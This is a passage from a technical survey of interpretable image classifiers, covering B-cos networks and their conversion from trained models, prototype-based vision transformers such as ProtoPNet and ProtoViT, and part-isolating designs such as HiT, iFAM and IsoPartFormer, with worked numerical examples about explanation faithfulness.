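If the beak's content weights are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the position prior is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the products are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.01, which add up to 0.43 rather than 1. With a prior that disagrees with the content, (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), they add up to only 0.17. Multiplying therefore weakens a head's output when content and position don't match, much as a B-cos unit does with a misaligned input. An alternative in the preprint adds the table to the scores before a single softmax, so the weights always add up to 1. Multiplying consistently gave better accuracy than the alternatives in B-cos transformers, though preliminary tests with conventional transformers showed no significant benefit.

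Because this prior changes only the attention weights, everything that reaches the logit still starts in the image, and the map is complete. The journal version goes back to adding embeddings. If X stands for the tokens as computed from the image, E for the position embeddings and M for the matrix that summarises the rest of the network, then

logits = M · (X + E) = M · X + M · E

and the map over the image contains only M · X. Suppose a patch supplies (3, 0) and its embedding supplies (0, 4). Their sum is the familiar (3, 4), and a unit with the weight (0.6, 0.8) outputs 5. Of this, 1.8 comes from the image and 3.2 from a vector that is the same for every photograph.

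Böhle and colleagues concede that maps over the image alone are therefore incomplete. They found no harm to interpretability in their experiments and left a design without such embeddings for future work. A user can compute M · E and report it next to the map as a separate number. Without that number, readers can't tell how much of a logit the highlighted pixels account for.

The journal version also tests replacing the single linear map from patches to tokens with four convolutional layers, called a convolutional stem. A convolution combines neighbouring pixels, so tokens already describe small local structures before attention first connects the whole image. Böhle and colleagues suggest that this stops the early attention layers from mixing patches that merely look alike, such as two unrelated patches of the same brown. With the stem, the maps became more coherent, less sparse and much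 better at locating objects, and they changed less when the image shifted diagonally by a few pixels. The stem itself consists of B-cos layers, so W(x) still traces contributions back to individual pixels.

### Converting a trained model with B-cosification

All these networks need training from scratch, which takes a lot of compute for large models. Arya and colleagues noticed that many ordinary networks are already B-cos networks with B = 1 and bias terms. They first rewrite such a network in B-cos form without changing its outputs.

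The main obstacle is the colour encoding, since the trained first layer expects three numbers per pixel. Standard preprocessing subtracts the average μ from each colour value and divides by the standard deviation σ. If this turns r into r′ = (r − μ)/σ, it turns 1 − r into exactly −r′. Arya and colleagues can therefore halve each first-layer weight w and use −w/2 for the matching extra channel:

(w/2) · r′ + (−w/2) · (−r′) = w · r′

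The outputs stay the same, and people can view the weights in colour. A small side effect is that a pixel with exactly the average colour becomes all zeros after preprocessing and can't contribute anything. The six-number encoding removed this problem for black pixels, but here it occurs for a particular shade of grey.

The network can keep its activation functions. ReLU is MaxOut with one of its two candidates fixed at zero, and GELU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, which can be included in W(x) like the cosines. Arya and colleagues also leave the weights at their trained lengths, because rescaling them would disrupt what the network has learned.

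At this stage the maps look as poor as those of any ordinary network. The next step is to set B to 2 and all biases to 0, which damages the predictions, and then fine-tune the model on its original task. Arya and colleagues also tried less abrupt methods on a ResNet-18, such as raising B gradually, learning B during training, or shrinking the biases over time. The sudden change worked about as well and was simpler. The model located objects much less well if B stayed at 1 or the biases were kept. In their examples, the explanations already resembled those of B-cos networks after one epoch (one pass through the training data).

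They also converted CLIP, a model that compares images with text, using a version with a convolutional image encoder. They trained the converted encoder to reproduce the original's image embeddings, which required no class labels. Maps explaining the model's similarity score between an image and a phrase such as "A photo of a cow" were rather diffuse. They got much sharper maps by reweighting the vectors that the last layer averages, so that those most similar to the phrase counted most. But the sharper maps explain this reweighted score rather than the one CLIP uses.

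### Copying a foundation model once

B-cosification worked less well for large pre-trained vision transformers. *Align Once to Explain* (Maser, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) keeps B-cosification's conversion step but replaces the fine-tuning. A converted copy of the model, the "student", learns from unlabelled images to produce the same internal features as the frozen original, the "teacher". The paper tests this on a supervised vision transformer and on two foundation models, which are large models that serve as a starting point for many tasks. The foundation models were DINOv3, trained on images without labels, and SigLIP2, trained on images paired with text.

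For each image, the training loss has three parts:

loss = (1 − cosine of the final image representations)

+ (1 − cosine of matching tokens, averaged over tokens and added up over three depths)

+ a penalty for differences in the size of the weights

The three depths are a third of the way through the network, two thirds of the way, and the end. Comparing tokens at the first two depths keeps the student from reaching the same final representation through very different intermediate steps. The penalty is necessary because the student's weights don't have length 1, so they could otherwise grow without limit during long training runs.

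Maser and colleagues chose the cosine because it ignores the scale of the features, which varies a lot between models. The choice made little difference. In the supplement to *ALign Once to Explain*, four losses gave ImageNet accuracies within half a percentage point of each other for both DINOv3 and SigLIP2.

The student keeps the teacher's attention mechanism and position embeddings, along with any class token and register tokens (extra learned tokens that belong to no patch). Keeping these is a good way to match the teacher, but it leaves the gap in the journal version's maps. The class and register tokens also start as learned vectors, so their contribution to a logit falls outside the image map too. The poster for *Align Once to Explain* lists replacing the linear patch projection with a convolutional stem as part of the conversion.

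The name reflects that a model needs this treatment only once. Afterwards the student can replace the teacher in many tasks, for example with a new linear classifier on top of its frozen features. B-cosifying a classifier, in contrast, requires labelled data for its task. The alignment used millions of images, compared with the billions used to train the original models.

Although the student learns by imitating a teacher, it gives the answers itself after training, so its map comes from the model that made the decision. In IA-ViT, the map comes from an interpreter that only imitates the predictor. The student's map still doesn't explain what the original DINOv3 did with the same image.

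How closely the student follows its teacher also depends on where in the network their features are compared. rmaser's model card *ALOEv2 (multi-resolution DINOv3)* describes a follow-up with 30,000 more training steps at three image resolutions. Its features have a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 with the teacher's at the three depths used in training, but only 0.78 to 0.86 after the final normalisation, which the loss didn't include. The follow-up also fixes a bug that had left the last transformer block out of the token comparison, so the original models didn't quite follow the published recipe.

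### One matrix for each image

An ordinary linear model applies the same weights to every input, so those weights show how it will treat any future input. A B-cos network computes a new W(x) for each image. The map for one photograph of a leopard may show that the spots supplied most of the logit, but it can't establish that the network relies on spots in general, or what it would do with a leopard in deep shade.

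Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations concern single images and don't directly show which features a model relies on across a dataset, so they suggest combining them with methods that study a network as a whole. They also warn that maps that seem meaningful individually could create a "false sense of security", and that they can give no formal guarantees about how the model will behave on images it hasn't seen.

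## Deciding by comparison with example parts: prototype transformers

A B-cos network computes a new weight matrix for each image, so its maps can't show what the network relies on in general. Prototype networks learn one set of example parts, called prototypes, and compare every image with it, which keeps part of the explanation fixed across images.

People often justify difficult identifications by comparison with typical examples. A birdwatcher might call a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look typical of that species, and a radiologist might compare a suspected tumour with images of typical tumours. Chen, Li and colleagues, including Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, built this kind of reasoning into a network called ProtoPNet. They described it in *This Looks Like That* (2018) and presented it at a conference in 2019.

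Proponents of ProtoPNet argue that a heatmap shows only which parts of an image a network relied on. If it highlights a bird's head, users still don't know why the head counted towards this species and not another. ProtoPNet also shows them a training photograph with a similar head, a score for the similarity, and how much this score added to the species' logit. Users can then check the comparisons and the arithmetic.

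### The ProtoPNet recipe

The original ProtoPNet uses a convolutional network to turn a bird photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of vectors, which play the same role as a transformer's patch tokens. It has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB-200, 2,000 in total, and each prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the grid.

To classify an image, the network measures the distance d between a prototype and every token, and converts each distance into a similarity:

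similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If we ignore it, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of about 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives about 0.7. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest similarity in the grid. A final linear layer computes the logits as weighted sums of these similarities.

Chen and colleagues show the score sheet for a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker:

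| Prototype | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| Wing | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| Third prototype shown | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| All others | | | 15.807 |
| Total | | | 32.736 |

The red-cockaded woodpecker got only 16.886 points. The final layer has no bias term, so the points on the full score sheet add up exactly to the logit. But the three prototypes shown supply only about half of the total, so someone who sees just those rows misses much of the decision.

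Training has three stages. In the first, the network learns its convolutional layers and prototypes together while the final weights stay at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for other classes. Besides the usual classification loss, this stage uses a cluster cost, which pulls at least one token of every training image close to a prototype of the image's class, and a separation cost, which pushes tokens away from the prototypes of other classes.

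Projection then replaces each prototype with the nearest token from a training image of the same class, so that every prototype has a corresponding photograph. The last stage adjusts only the final weights and pushes those connecting a prototype to classes other than its own towards zero. Chen and colleagues do this to avoid arguments of the form "this bird belongs to one species because it lacks the parts of another".

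*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives three reasons why people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the final layer is simple, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. We can verify the first two from the equations. The third is an empirical claim about what the network has learned, and most of the disagreement over prototype transformers is about it.

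### From a similarity grid to a heatmap

Each prototype gives a 7 × 7 grid of similarities. ProtoPNet enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation and overlays it as a heatmap. It then draws a box around the pixels with the top 5% of values. It produces the picture of the "prototypical part" by applying the same procedure to the training photograph that supplied the prototype.

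This heatmap shows how similar each cell is to one prototype, not how much each cell contributed to the logit. Only the best match enters the logit, so a second warm area on the map contributed nothing. To map the contributions, we would have to assign each prototype's full contribution to its best-matching cell.

Enlarging the grid also relies on the locality assumption that each vector mainly describes its own place in the image. Even if this is true, the two pictures don't show why the network scored the parts as similar. Two heads may match because of their colour, shape or the blur behind them.

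### Prototypes that match the background

In *ProtoPFormer*, Xue, Huang and colleagues (2022) replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer. They dropped the class token and compared the patch tokens with the prototypes. The similarity maps became scattered, and prototypes often matched the background. For a red-winged blackbird, for example, two prototypes responded strongly to places outside the bird. Xue and colleagues call this "distraction" and attribute it to self-attention mixing the tokens.

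When a prototype matches the background, the problem may be in what the network learned or in the map, and we can't determine which from the picture alone. The network may have learned that a species or breed tends to appear in certain surroundings, in which case the map is accurate. Xue and colleagues found that other prototype models matched grass when identifying dogs, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the background token may contain information about the animal, in which case the map points to the wrong place.

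Besides changing the backbone, they left out projection, the cluster cost and the separation cost from their transformer version of ProtoPNet, because it was more accurate without them. These steps tie prototypes to the tokens of their own class, so self-attention may not be the only cause of the scattered maps.

ProtoPFormer splits the decision between two branches. The local branch compares patch tokens with prototypes of parts. Before the last block, it uses attention rollout to estimate which tokens influenced the class token most, and keeps 81 of the 196 tokens for birds and dogs or 121 for cars. The last block and the prototypes then use only these tokens. An additional loss fits a bell-shaped surface to each similarity map and penalises maps that spread too widely. It also penalises prototypes of the same class whose maps are centred close together.

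The global branch compares the class token with prototypes of whole objects. These tend to capture pose, such as a Gordon setter seen from the front or the side. The model combines the two results:

logit = λ_g · global logit + λ_l · local logit

where λ_g and λ_l are fixed weights. Each branch can correct the other. For an indigo bunting, the global branch slightly preferred the boat-tailed grackle, but the local branch found close matches for the bunting's head, belly and feet. With a scissor-tailed flycatcher, the local branch was wrong and the global branch corrected it.

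The resulting maps look much tidier, but this is weak evidence of faithfulness because the training loss directly rewards tidy maps. Removing background tokens before the last block also can't undo the mixing of tokens in earlier blocks. The global branch's contribution to ProtoPFormer's logit has no location, so a map of parts can explain only some of that logit.

### ProtoViT

Ma, Donnelly and colleagues (2024), again including Rudin and Chen, present ProtoViT in *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers*. ProtoViT instead keeps projection and lets a prototype cover several neighbouring patches whose arrangement can change from image to image.

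The model starts by subtracting the class token from each patch token:

feature = patch token − class token

Suppose the beak's token is (3, 2), the water's is (1, 3) and the class token is (1, 2). The cosine similarity between the beak and water tokens is 0.79. Subtracting the class token from each gives (2, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine similarity is 0. The subtraction removes what each patch shares with the whole image and leaves what is distinctive about that patch.

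Ma and colleagues tested this by comparing a model that used the class token with one that didn't. On the CUB-200 test images, subtraction raised the average similarity to the correct class's prototypes by 0.625, on a scale from −4 to 4, and increased the lead over the closest wrong class by 0.375. So the prototypes became more specific to their classes.

However, the class token holds information from the whole image, and subtracting it puts this information into every feature. ProtoViT therefore can't be region-faithful. For example, repainting the water could change the beak's feature even if attention had never altered the beak's token.

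**Greedy matching.** Each prototype consists of four smaller vectors, or sub-prototypes. Ma and colleagues chose four because ProtoPNet's grid has 7 × 7 cells and a transformer's has 14 × 14, so four patches cover the same share of the image as one ProtoPNet cell. The model matches them to the image as follows:

1. Compute the cosine between every sub-prototype and every feature.
2. Match the pair with the highest cosine.
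3. Set aside that sub-prototype and that patch, so neither can match again.
4. Repeat with the remaining pairs until every sub-prototype has a patch.

The matching is greedy because the model never revises an earlier match. Suppose sub-prototype A has cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with two patches, and B has cosines of 0.85 and 0.1 with the same patches. The model matches A with the first patch and B with the second, for a total of 1.0, although the opposite pairing would give 1.65. The score is still the exact sum of the cosines for the reported matches, but another set of matches might have a higher total.

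The **adjacency mask** limits each new match to patches within r positions of the last one, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. Without it, a prototype's four matches could lie anywhere. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, part of a prototype matched a least tern's beak while other parts matched its feet, which are also slim. Ma and colleagues use r = 1, so each patch must touch the previous one. The four patches can then form a square, a bent line or a row, which helps when a bird turns its head or stretches a wing.

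**Adaptive slots.** Some parts need fewer than four patches. Each sub-prototype occupies a slot, and the model learns a number v for the slot that determines whether to keep it:

keep = 1 / (1 + e^(−100v))

The factor of 100 makes this almost a switch, since a v of 0.05 gives 0.993 and a v of −0.05 gives 0.007. Slots belong to the prototype rather than the image, so after training the same slots stay on or off for every photograph.

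Switching slots off would reduce a prototype's maximum score, so the model rescales the total:

score = (4 / number of slots kept) × sum of the kept cosines

For example, suppose the four cosines are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, and training has pruned the last slot. The kept cosines add up to 2.4, and the score is 2.4 × 4/3 = 3.2. With all four slots, the score would have been 2.6. The rescaled score is four times the average of the kept cosines, so removing a slot that usually matches badly raises the score.

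### The four training stages

ProtoViT's training follows ProtoPNet's, with an extra stage for the slots:

1. Train the transformer and the prototypes with all slots on and the final layer fixed. The losses include versions of the cluster and separation costs. A coherence loss penalises the two least similar sub-prototypes within each prototype, and an orthogonality loss encourages different prototypes of a class to represent different features.
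2. Freeze everything except the slot values and train these with the classification and coherence losses. The coherence loss gets a much lower weight here, because it could otherwise remove all the slots.
3. Round each slot to 0 or 1, then project each prototype onto the most similar group of patches in the training images.
4. Adjust the final layer, with a penalty that favours positive evidence, as in ProtoPNet.

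The coherence loss is meant to keep each prototype to a single part, which adjacency alone can't do because neighbouring patches may belong to different parts. Without this loss, one prototype for the myrtle warbler mixed the bird's wing and belly; with it, the prototype covered only the striped belly.

Every token corresponds to one patch, so ProtoViT can draw boxes around the matched patches without enlarging a coarse grid. The boxes show exactly which tokens the model used, but the information in those tokens may have come from elsewhere in the image. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that deep convolutional networks share it, because their later layers can also cover the whole image. The problem is severe in ProtoViT. Tomczyk and colleagues found that its accuracy fell almost to chance when the transformer processed each matched region without the rest of the image.

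### The dispute over projection

Ma and colleagues consider projection essential. Without it, they write, prototypes are "just arbitrary learned tensors in the latent space", with no clear meaning. An interface can always show the nearest training patch, but that patch may be far from the prototype. They therefore don't count ProtoPFormer as inherently interpretable.

The distance between an unprojected prototype and its nearest training token can make the similarity score misleading. Suppose the prototype is (1, 0) and the nearest training token, whose patch is shown to the user, is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.8. A token (0.8, −0.6) from a new image also has a cosine of 0.8 with the prototype, which counts as a good match, but its cosine with the displayed training token is only 0.28. The user sees a high similarity score next to two patches that the network represents quite differently.

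Xue and colleagues omit projection partly because it lowered accuracy with transformer backbones, although they don't report by how much. They also see their prototypes as abstractions from the whole training set, so they don't think a single patch should have to represent one.

Ma and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because the prototypes weren't close enough to any real token. This seems plausible because ProtoPFormer's training has no cluster cost to explicitly pull prototypes towards the tokens of their class, so projection may move them a long way. ProtoViT trains with such a cost and is slightly more accurate than ProtoPFormer, even after projection. But the two accuracies aren't directly comparable, because Ma and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird, whereas Xue and colleagues used full photographs.

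Ma and colleagues also cite a theorem of Chen and colleagues, which guarantees that projection won't change a correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little and the top two logits are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the formula requires a gap of between about 13.9 and 16.2. The two woodpecker totals above are 15.9 apart, so even such a clear prediction is close to the limit. The theorem also assumes ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity, whereas ProtoViT uses cosines. It explains why small movements should do little harm, but we still need to measure accuracy before and after projection.

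Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2024), in *ProtoS-ViT*, object to projection for a different reason. They cite two theories of how the brain represents a concept, either through several examples or through an abstraction from them, and point out that a single training patch fits neither. This is a reason to doubt that projection imitates human thinking, but it doesn't resolve Ma and colleagues' concern about whether users can know what a vector inside the network stands for.

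One compromise is to show a group of examples for each prototype. ProtoConcept, an earlier design by some of ProtoViT's developers, defines a prototype by all the training patches within a certain distance of it. Ma and colleagues accept this as a well-defined alternative to projection. Designers who keep unprojected prototypes could at least report how far each one is from the patch shown for it.

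Projection is useful but solves only part of the problem. It ensures that the vector used in the calculation is that of a real training token. If that token sits at a beak but also encodes the legs, the photograph will show a beak, but the score will partly reflect the legs. The same can happen in the new image, so the boxes may surround a beak in both images when the match is between legs.

### Fewer prototypes, shared between classes

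To preserve locality, ProtoS-ViT keeps a pretrained transformer frozen and trains only a small network on top of it. The added layers process each token separately, then compare it with prototypes used by all classes. For each patch, a softmax turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1. Small filters then combine each prototype's shares over neighbouring patches, without mixing prototypes, so its score can reflect both its strongest match and how it is spread across the image.

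The final layer uses only positive weights, so a prototype can never count against a class. Other losses encourage the model to use few prototypes. On CUB-200 it kept 39 in total, compared with 2,000 in ProtoPNet, and used about six for each prediction. A score sheet can therefore show nearly all the evidence, and Turbé and colleagues print the percentage of the logit that the displayed prototypes account for, which ProtoPNet's woodpecker sheet lacks.

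Training the transformer as well could improve accuracy, but Turbé and colleagues found that it made the explanations worse. Freezing the transformer prevents training on the new task from adding more mixing, but it can't remove the mixing that Aniraj and colleagues found in pretrained transformers.

PDiscoFormer (2024) draws its evidence from a fixed set of parts. Tomczyk and colleagues describe this family of methods as learning parts that should cover the same region in every image of a category. A wing in one photograph can then be compared with a wing in another, whereas ProtoPNet searches the whole image for each prototype's best match. A non-parametric method by Zhu and colleagues (2025) builds part prototypes from a foundation model's features instead of learning them as free weights. This should make prototypes less likely to drift from real features, though a prototype that averages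 many tokens may still not match any single token.

### Class queries instead of examples

INTR and Prompt-CAM explain decisions through attention. INTR learns a query for each class, and a decoder uses these queries to search the image through attention, so each class has its own attention map, unlike in attention rollout. Prompt-CAM uses class-specific prompts in a similar way. These prompts are learned tokens added to the transformer's input.

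These designs don't need to store example parts or decide how to display them. But Ma and colleagues object that an attention map shows where the important pixels are and not how the model uses them, as Chen and colleagues objected about heatmaps in 2018. When a leopard query attends to a paw, the user sees no typical leopard paw to compare it with. The attention weights also apply to tokens that have already exchanged information, so the map has the same location problem as a prototype's similarity map.

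### SIC: similar images with B-cos maps

A ProtoPNet heatmap gives one similarity score per token, and reading it as a map of the image requires assuming that each token corresponds to the pixels at its position. *SIC* (Wolf, Kavak and colleagues, 2025) avoids this assumption by building the network from B-cos layers, which make it possible to trace a similarity score back to individual pixels.

SIC compares whole images instead of parts. A B-cos network turns each image into one vector with no negative entries. For every class, SIC stores a few such vectors from training images, called support vectors, and computes

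logit = b + sum of (similarity to each support vector) / T

where b and T are constants. After each training epoch, it divides the vectors of each class into clusters and replaces each cluster's centre with the nearest vector from a real training image. This amounts to projection for whole images, so every comparison has a photograph to go with it.

For a photograph of a golden retriever, SIC shows the user the most similar training images and their scores. One contribution map shows which pixels of the new photograph produced the similarity, and another shows which pixels shaped each support vector. If one map highlights a dog's face and the other a garden fence, something is probably wrong. However, SIC doesn't match parts between the images, so the user has to judge whether the highlighted areas correspond.

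Wolf and colleagues build on an earlier classifier that turned distances into probabilities with a softmax. Because these probabilities must add up to 1, at least one training image will appear similar even if the input resembles none of them. SIC's similarities don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low. ProtoS-ViT has a milder version of the softmax problem because it divides a patch's shares among the prototypes even if the patch resembles none of them.

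The maps also helped Wolf and colleagues find a fault in their training. Some support images had negative contributions in the corners, which the network was using to shrink scores that were too large. They attributed this to too small a value of T, and retraining with a larger T helped.

SIC's developers call its explanations faithful because they satisfy the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues, including completeness. Satisfying these axioms doesn't make the explanations region-faithful or guarantee that they predict removal effects. One of the three networks tested was a hybrid vision transformer. Its maps, like those of other B-cos transformers, give no credit to a patch that only redirects attention.

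## Letting each piece of evidence see only its own pixels

Prototypes and B-cos maps both let self-attention mix tokens freely, so a match at the beak may depend on pixels from the legs. Other designs restrict this mixing. A region should then get credit only for what the network can compute from that region's pixels. If some evidence requires two regions, the network credits them jointly.

This idea predates vision transformers. BagNet, a convolutional network that Brendel and Bethge presented in 2019, classifies small patches of an image separately and adds up their scores. If three patches of a photograph score 2, 1.5 and −0.5 for "leopard", the logit is 3, and the three scores are the heatmap. The map is complete, and it is region-faithful because repainting the rest of the photograph can't change a patch's score. If the patches don't overlap, the scores also predict removal effects,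 apart from the score of the blank patch that replaces the original. All three kinds of faithfulness can hold at once, at least in a model this simple.

However, no patch's score can take another patch into account. Suppose only one species has both a red bill and yellow legs, and the right score is 1 if both are visible and 0 otherwise. The score is 0 when only the bill is visible, so the bill should get no credit, and neither should the legs. But then the credits add up to 0 when both are visible, and the score should be 1. Giving a credit of 1 to the bill and legs as a group gives the right score in every case.

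You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this in *Sum-of-Parts*. For some functions in which features act jointly, any model that credits features one at a time must have some error, and the bounds they calculate on that error grow exponentially with the number of features. Part of this growth occurs because they define the error as a sum over every subset of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. They also prove that a model that can credit groups of features needs at most m groups to bring the error to zero for a polynomial with m terms. This shows that suitable groups exist, but not that training will find them.

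### Keeping patch tokens apart

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, apply BagNet's idea to a transformer. Their Hindered Transformer (HiT) doesn't let patch tokens attend to each other. If c is the class token and p_i is the token of patch i, each block computes

c′ = c + Attention(query from c, keys and values from the patches)

p_i′ = p_i + MLP(p_i)

leaving out normalisation. The class token collects content from the patches but never passes any back. It also skips the MLP, because a nonlinear layer would blend the contributions so that nobody could separate them again. After the last block, the class token is therefore its starting value plus one vector for each patch and block. Applying the final linear layer to each of these vectors gives the patch's credit.

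The starting value and the bias terms don't come from any patch. HiT divides them equally among all patches, which makes the map complete but gives every patch a little credit that doesn't depend on its pixels.

The attention weights create a larger gap. Suppose two patches hold content worth 4 and 2 points for "leopard", and their attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Their credits are then 3 and 0.5. Repainting the second patch so that it attracts as much attention as the first makes both weights 0.5. The first patch's credit falls to 2, although the pixels in that patch haven't changed. The content of each credit is local, but its size depends on the whole image, so HiT isn't strictly region-faithful.

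HiT's maps also look finer than the evidence behind them. The network starts with patches of 8 × 8 pixels and twice averages each 2 × 2 group of tokens, which improves accuracy. In the last blocks, which supply most of the evidence, each token covers 32 × 32 pixels. The map divides that token's credit equally among the 16 original patches inside it. Jeanneret and colleagues found that replacing the averaging with overlapping convolutions raised accuracy further, but the convolutions let information pass between neighbouring tokens again.

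### Choosing groups for each image

You and colleagues' own design, Sum-of-Parts (SOP), looks for suitable groups in every image. It computes

logit = c₁ · h(g₁ ⊙ x) + … + c_m · h(g_m ⊙ x)

where x is the image and g_i is a mask that keeps the patches of group i and sets the rest to zero. The function h is an ordinary pretrained classifier, which stays frozen, and c_i is the weight of group i.

A generator first uses features of the whole image to pick the highest-scoring 20% of patches for each group. The classifier then processes each masked image separately. Finally, a selector compares the results and assigns the weights. It uses sparsemax, a variant of softmax that can set weights to exactly 0, so users have fewer groups to inspect.

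Once the masks are fixed, group i's score, h(g_i ⊙ x), depends only on the pixels in that group. Its weight c_i also depends on the other groups, because the selector compares them all. If a group has a score of 5 and a weight of 0.6, its credit is 3, but a change elsewhere in the image could lower the weight to 0.4 and the credit to 2.

The experiments used up to 20 groups. With 20 groups that each cover a fifth of the image, a patch belongs to four groups on average, so it has no credit of its own. The groups also aren't fixed across images, so a group that covers the wing in one photograph may have no counterpart in the next. Users therefore can't compare wings across images as they can with part prototypes.

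### Hiding the background from the classifier

Many earlier models select a region by multiplying deep features by a mask. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, point out that this "late masking" lets in information from outside the region in two ways. The features already contain information from the rest of the image, and a soft mask gives even rejected locations a small positive weight.

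Their design, iFAM (Inherently Faithful Attention Maps), runs two transformers. The first one sees the whole image and uses PDiscoFormer to divide it into a background and several foreground parts. The second sees only the foreground. In each of its blocks,

attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ/√D + M)

where Q and K hold the queries and keys, and D is their dimension. M_ij is −∞ if token i or token j belongs to the background, and 0 otherwise. Since e^(−∞) is 0, background tokens get no weight at all.

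A hard (yes-or-no) mask blocks the gradients the first transformer needs to learn which regions help. iFAM therefore computes its answer with the hard mask but calculates the gradients as if the mask were soft, which is known as the straight-through method.

Users can exclude individual foreground parts after training. In one dataset of cats and dogs, most of the cats in the training photographs were indoors and most of the dogs were outdoors, while all the test photographs were taken indoors. In a model with eight parts, one had learned to mark indoor furnishings. Excluding it raised accuracy on the harder group from 78.8% to 81.7% without retraining.

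However, iFAM merges all the foreground parts into a single mask before it classifies the image. Information can still pass between the beak and legs, so the guarantee covers the foreground as a whole but not each part. The 2026 paper on metonymy by Aniraj and colleagues extends the guarantee to each part when predicting attributes such as bill colour, by giving every part its own copy of the class token and allowing attention only within the part.

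When information could leak in from outside a mask, a small piece of a part was enough to predict the part's attributes. The masks grew under isolation because each one had to include all the pixels its predictions needed.

### IsoPartFormer

Tomczyk and colleagues take the idea furthest. Their IsoPartFormer uses the same set of parts for every image in a dataset, encodes each part alone, and includes separate terms for pairs of parts in the logit.

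It starts by finding the parts. DINOv2, a transformer pretrained without labels, supplies features that separate the object from the background, and the model crops the image to the object. It then assigns each patch to one of six coarse parts by comparing the patch's features with learned centres. It also divides the coarse parts into 16 finer ones, each of which must lie within its parent. The classifier uses only the coarse parts, and the finer ones help the model learn better coarse parts.

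Training uses class labels but doesn't require anyone to mark parts such as heads or wings. The model repeatedly classifies images by comparing their parts with those of a few labelled examples. Additional losses encourage clear boundaries, connected regions and the presence of every part.

Each part then enters the transformer as a separate sequence containing only its own patches and a copy of the class and register tokens, so no masking is needed. The model also shifts the position embeddings to centre the part in the grid, so the network processes a head the same way wherever it was in the photograph. In the main version, the first 36 of the transformer's 40 blocks stay frozen and the last four are trained on isolated parts. The part's descriptor, f_k, is the average of its patch tokens after the last block.

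For a pair of parts u and v, the model takes their separate tokens after the frozen blocks and runs both sets together through the last four blocks to produce a pair descriptor, f_uv. This is a separate calculation, so it doesn't change the descriptors of the individual parts. Six parts form 15 pairs.

Tomczyk and colleagues call the parts nodes and the pairs edges of a graph. For class c, the model learns one prototype per part, P_ck, and one per pair, Q_c,uv. The terms are

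node term = s · w_k · (cos(f_k, P_ck) − 1)

edge term = (s′ / number of pairs) · (cos(f_uv, Q_c,uv) − 1)

The logit is the sum of all node and edge terms. Here s and s′ are learned constants, and w_k is the share of the object's patches in part k.

For example, suppose a bird has only a head, which covers a quarter of it, and a wing, which covers the rest. If s is 40 and s′ is 20, the terms for two classes might be:

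| Term | Cosine with tern | Tern term | Cosine with gull | Gull term | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.90 | −1.0 | 0.60 | −4.0 | 3.0 |
| Wing | 0.80 | −6.0 | 0.75 | −7.5 | 1.5 |
| Head and wing | 0.85 | −3.0 | 0.70 | −6.0 | 3.0 |
| Logit | | −10.0 | | −17.5 | 7.5 |

Each term is a penalty for an imperfect match and can't be positive, because a cosine is at most 1. The raw terms would mislead most readers, because the wing lowers the tern's score by 6 points but lowers the gull's by more. IsoPartFormer therefore shows differences, as in the last column, but subtracts the average for the three next most likely classes. These differences add up exactly to the predicted class's lead over that average.

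Some of the pair's 3.0 points may repeat the head's evidence rather than add evidence that needs both parts. The pair's descriptor contains everything about the head that the last four blocks can use, and training rewards every term for identifying the class on its own. If one of the six parts disappears, the model can also lose evidence from the five pairs that include it, in addition to the part's own node term.

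The prototypes are learned vectors without a projection step, and the interface shows similar parts from training photographs, so Ma and colleagues' objection to ProtoPFormer applies here too.

### What "by construction" guarantees

Tomczyk and colleagues describe their explanations as faithful by construction, and You and colleagues use a similar phrase. That description is justified for IsoPartFormer's descriptors. Once the parts are fixed, the head's descriptor can't contain any information from the wing's pixels, and we can verify this from the equations alone.

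But the model chooses the parts using features of the whole image, so the choice itself can carry information too. In an extreme case, a selector could recognise the species from the background, then select a triangular region on every tern and a square one on every gull. The classifier could then identify the species from the region's outline alone. It would receive only the pixels inside the region, but their content would be irrelevant. Aniraj and colleagues warn in their iFAM paper that a selector trained only to help classification can encode the class in its selection.

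IsoPartFormer's encoder has access to a part's outline, because the position embeddings record which grid positions the part occupies. The outline is often legitimate evidence, since a forked tail is part of what a tern looks like. It is a problem when something outside the part changes where the model draws the boundary.

Pixels outside a part affect its term more directly through the weight w_k. Suppose the head in the example covers 20 patches and the wing 60. If a leaf hides half the wing, the head's share rises from 0.25 to 0.4, and its contribution to the tern's lead rises from 3.0 to 4.8, even if every pixel of the head stays the same. IsoPartFormer's node terms are therefore strictly region-faithful only as long as the parts and their areas are fixed. Cropping adds another dependence, because a different outline for the whole bird changes the head's scale in the network's input.

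You et al. are the only ones who test directly whether the choice of region reveals the class. They trained separate networks to predict an image's class from SOP's masks, without any pixels. On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, a convolutional network got 0.10% right, which is chance level. With masks from some post-hoc methods, it got up to 13.4% right.

This result is good for SOP, but it is surprising. SOP's groups matched the outlines of objects better than those of any other method in the comparison, and the outline of a giraffe should give at least a hint of what the object is. The network may have failed to learn from these masks for some reason other than a lack of information in them. The test also leaves out the group weights, which could carry information of their own.

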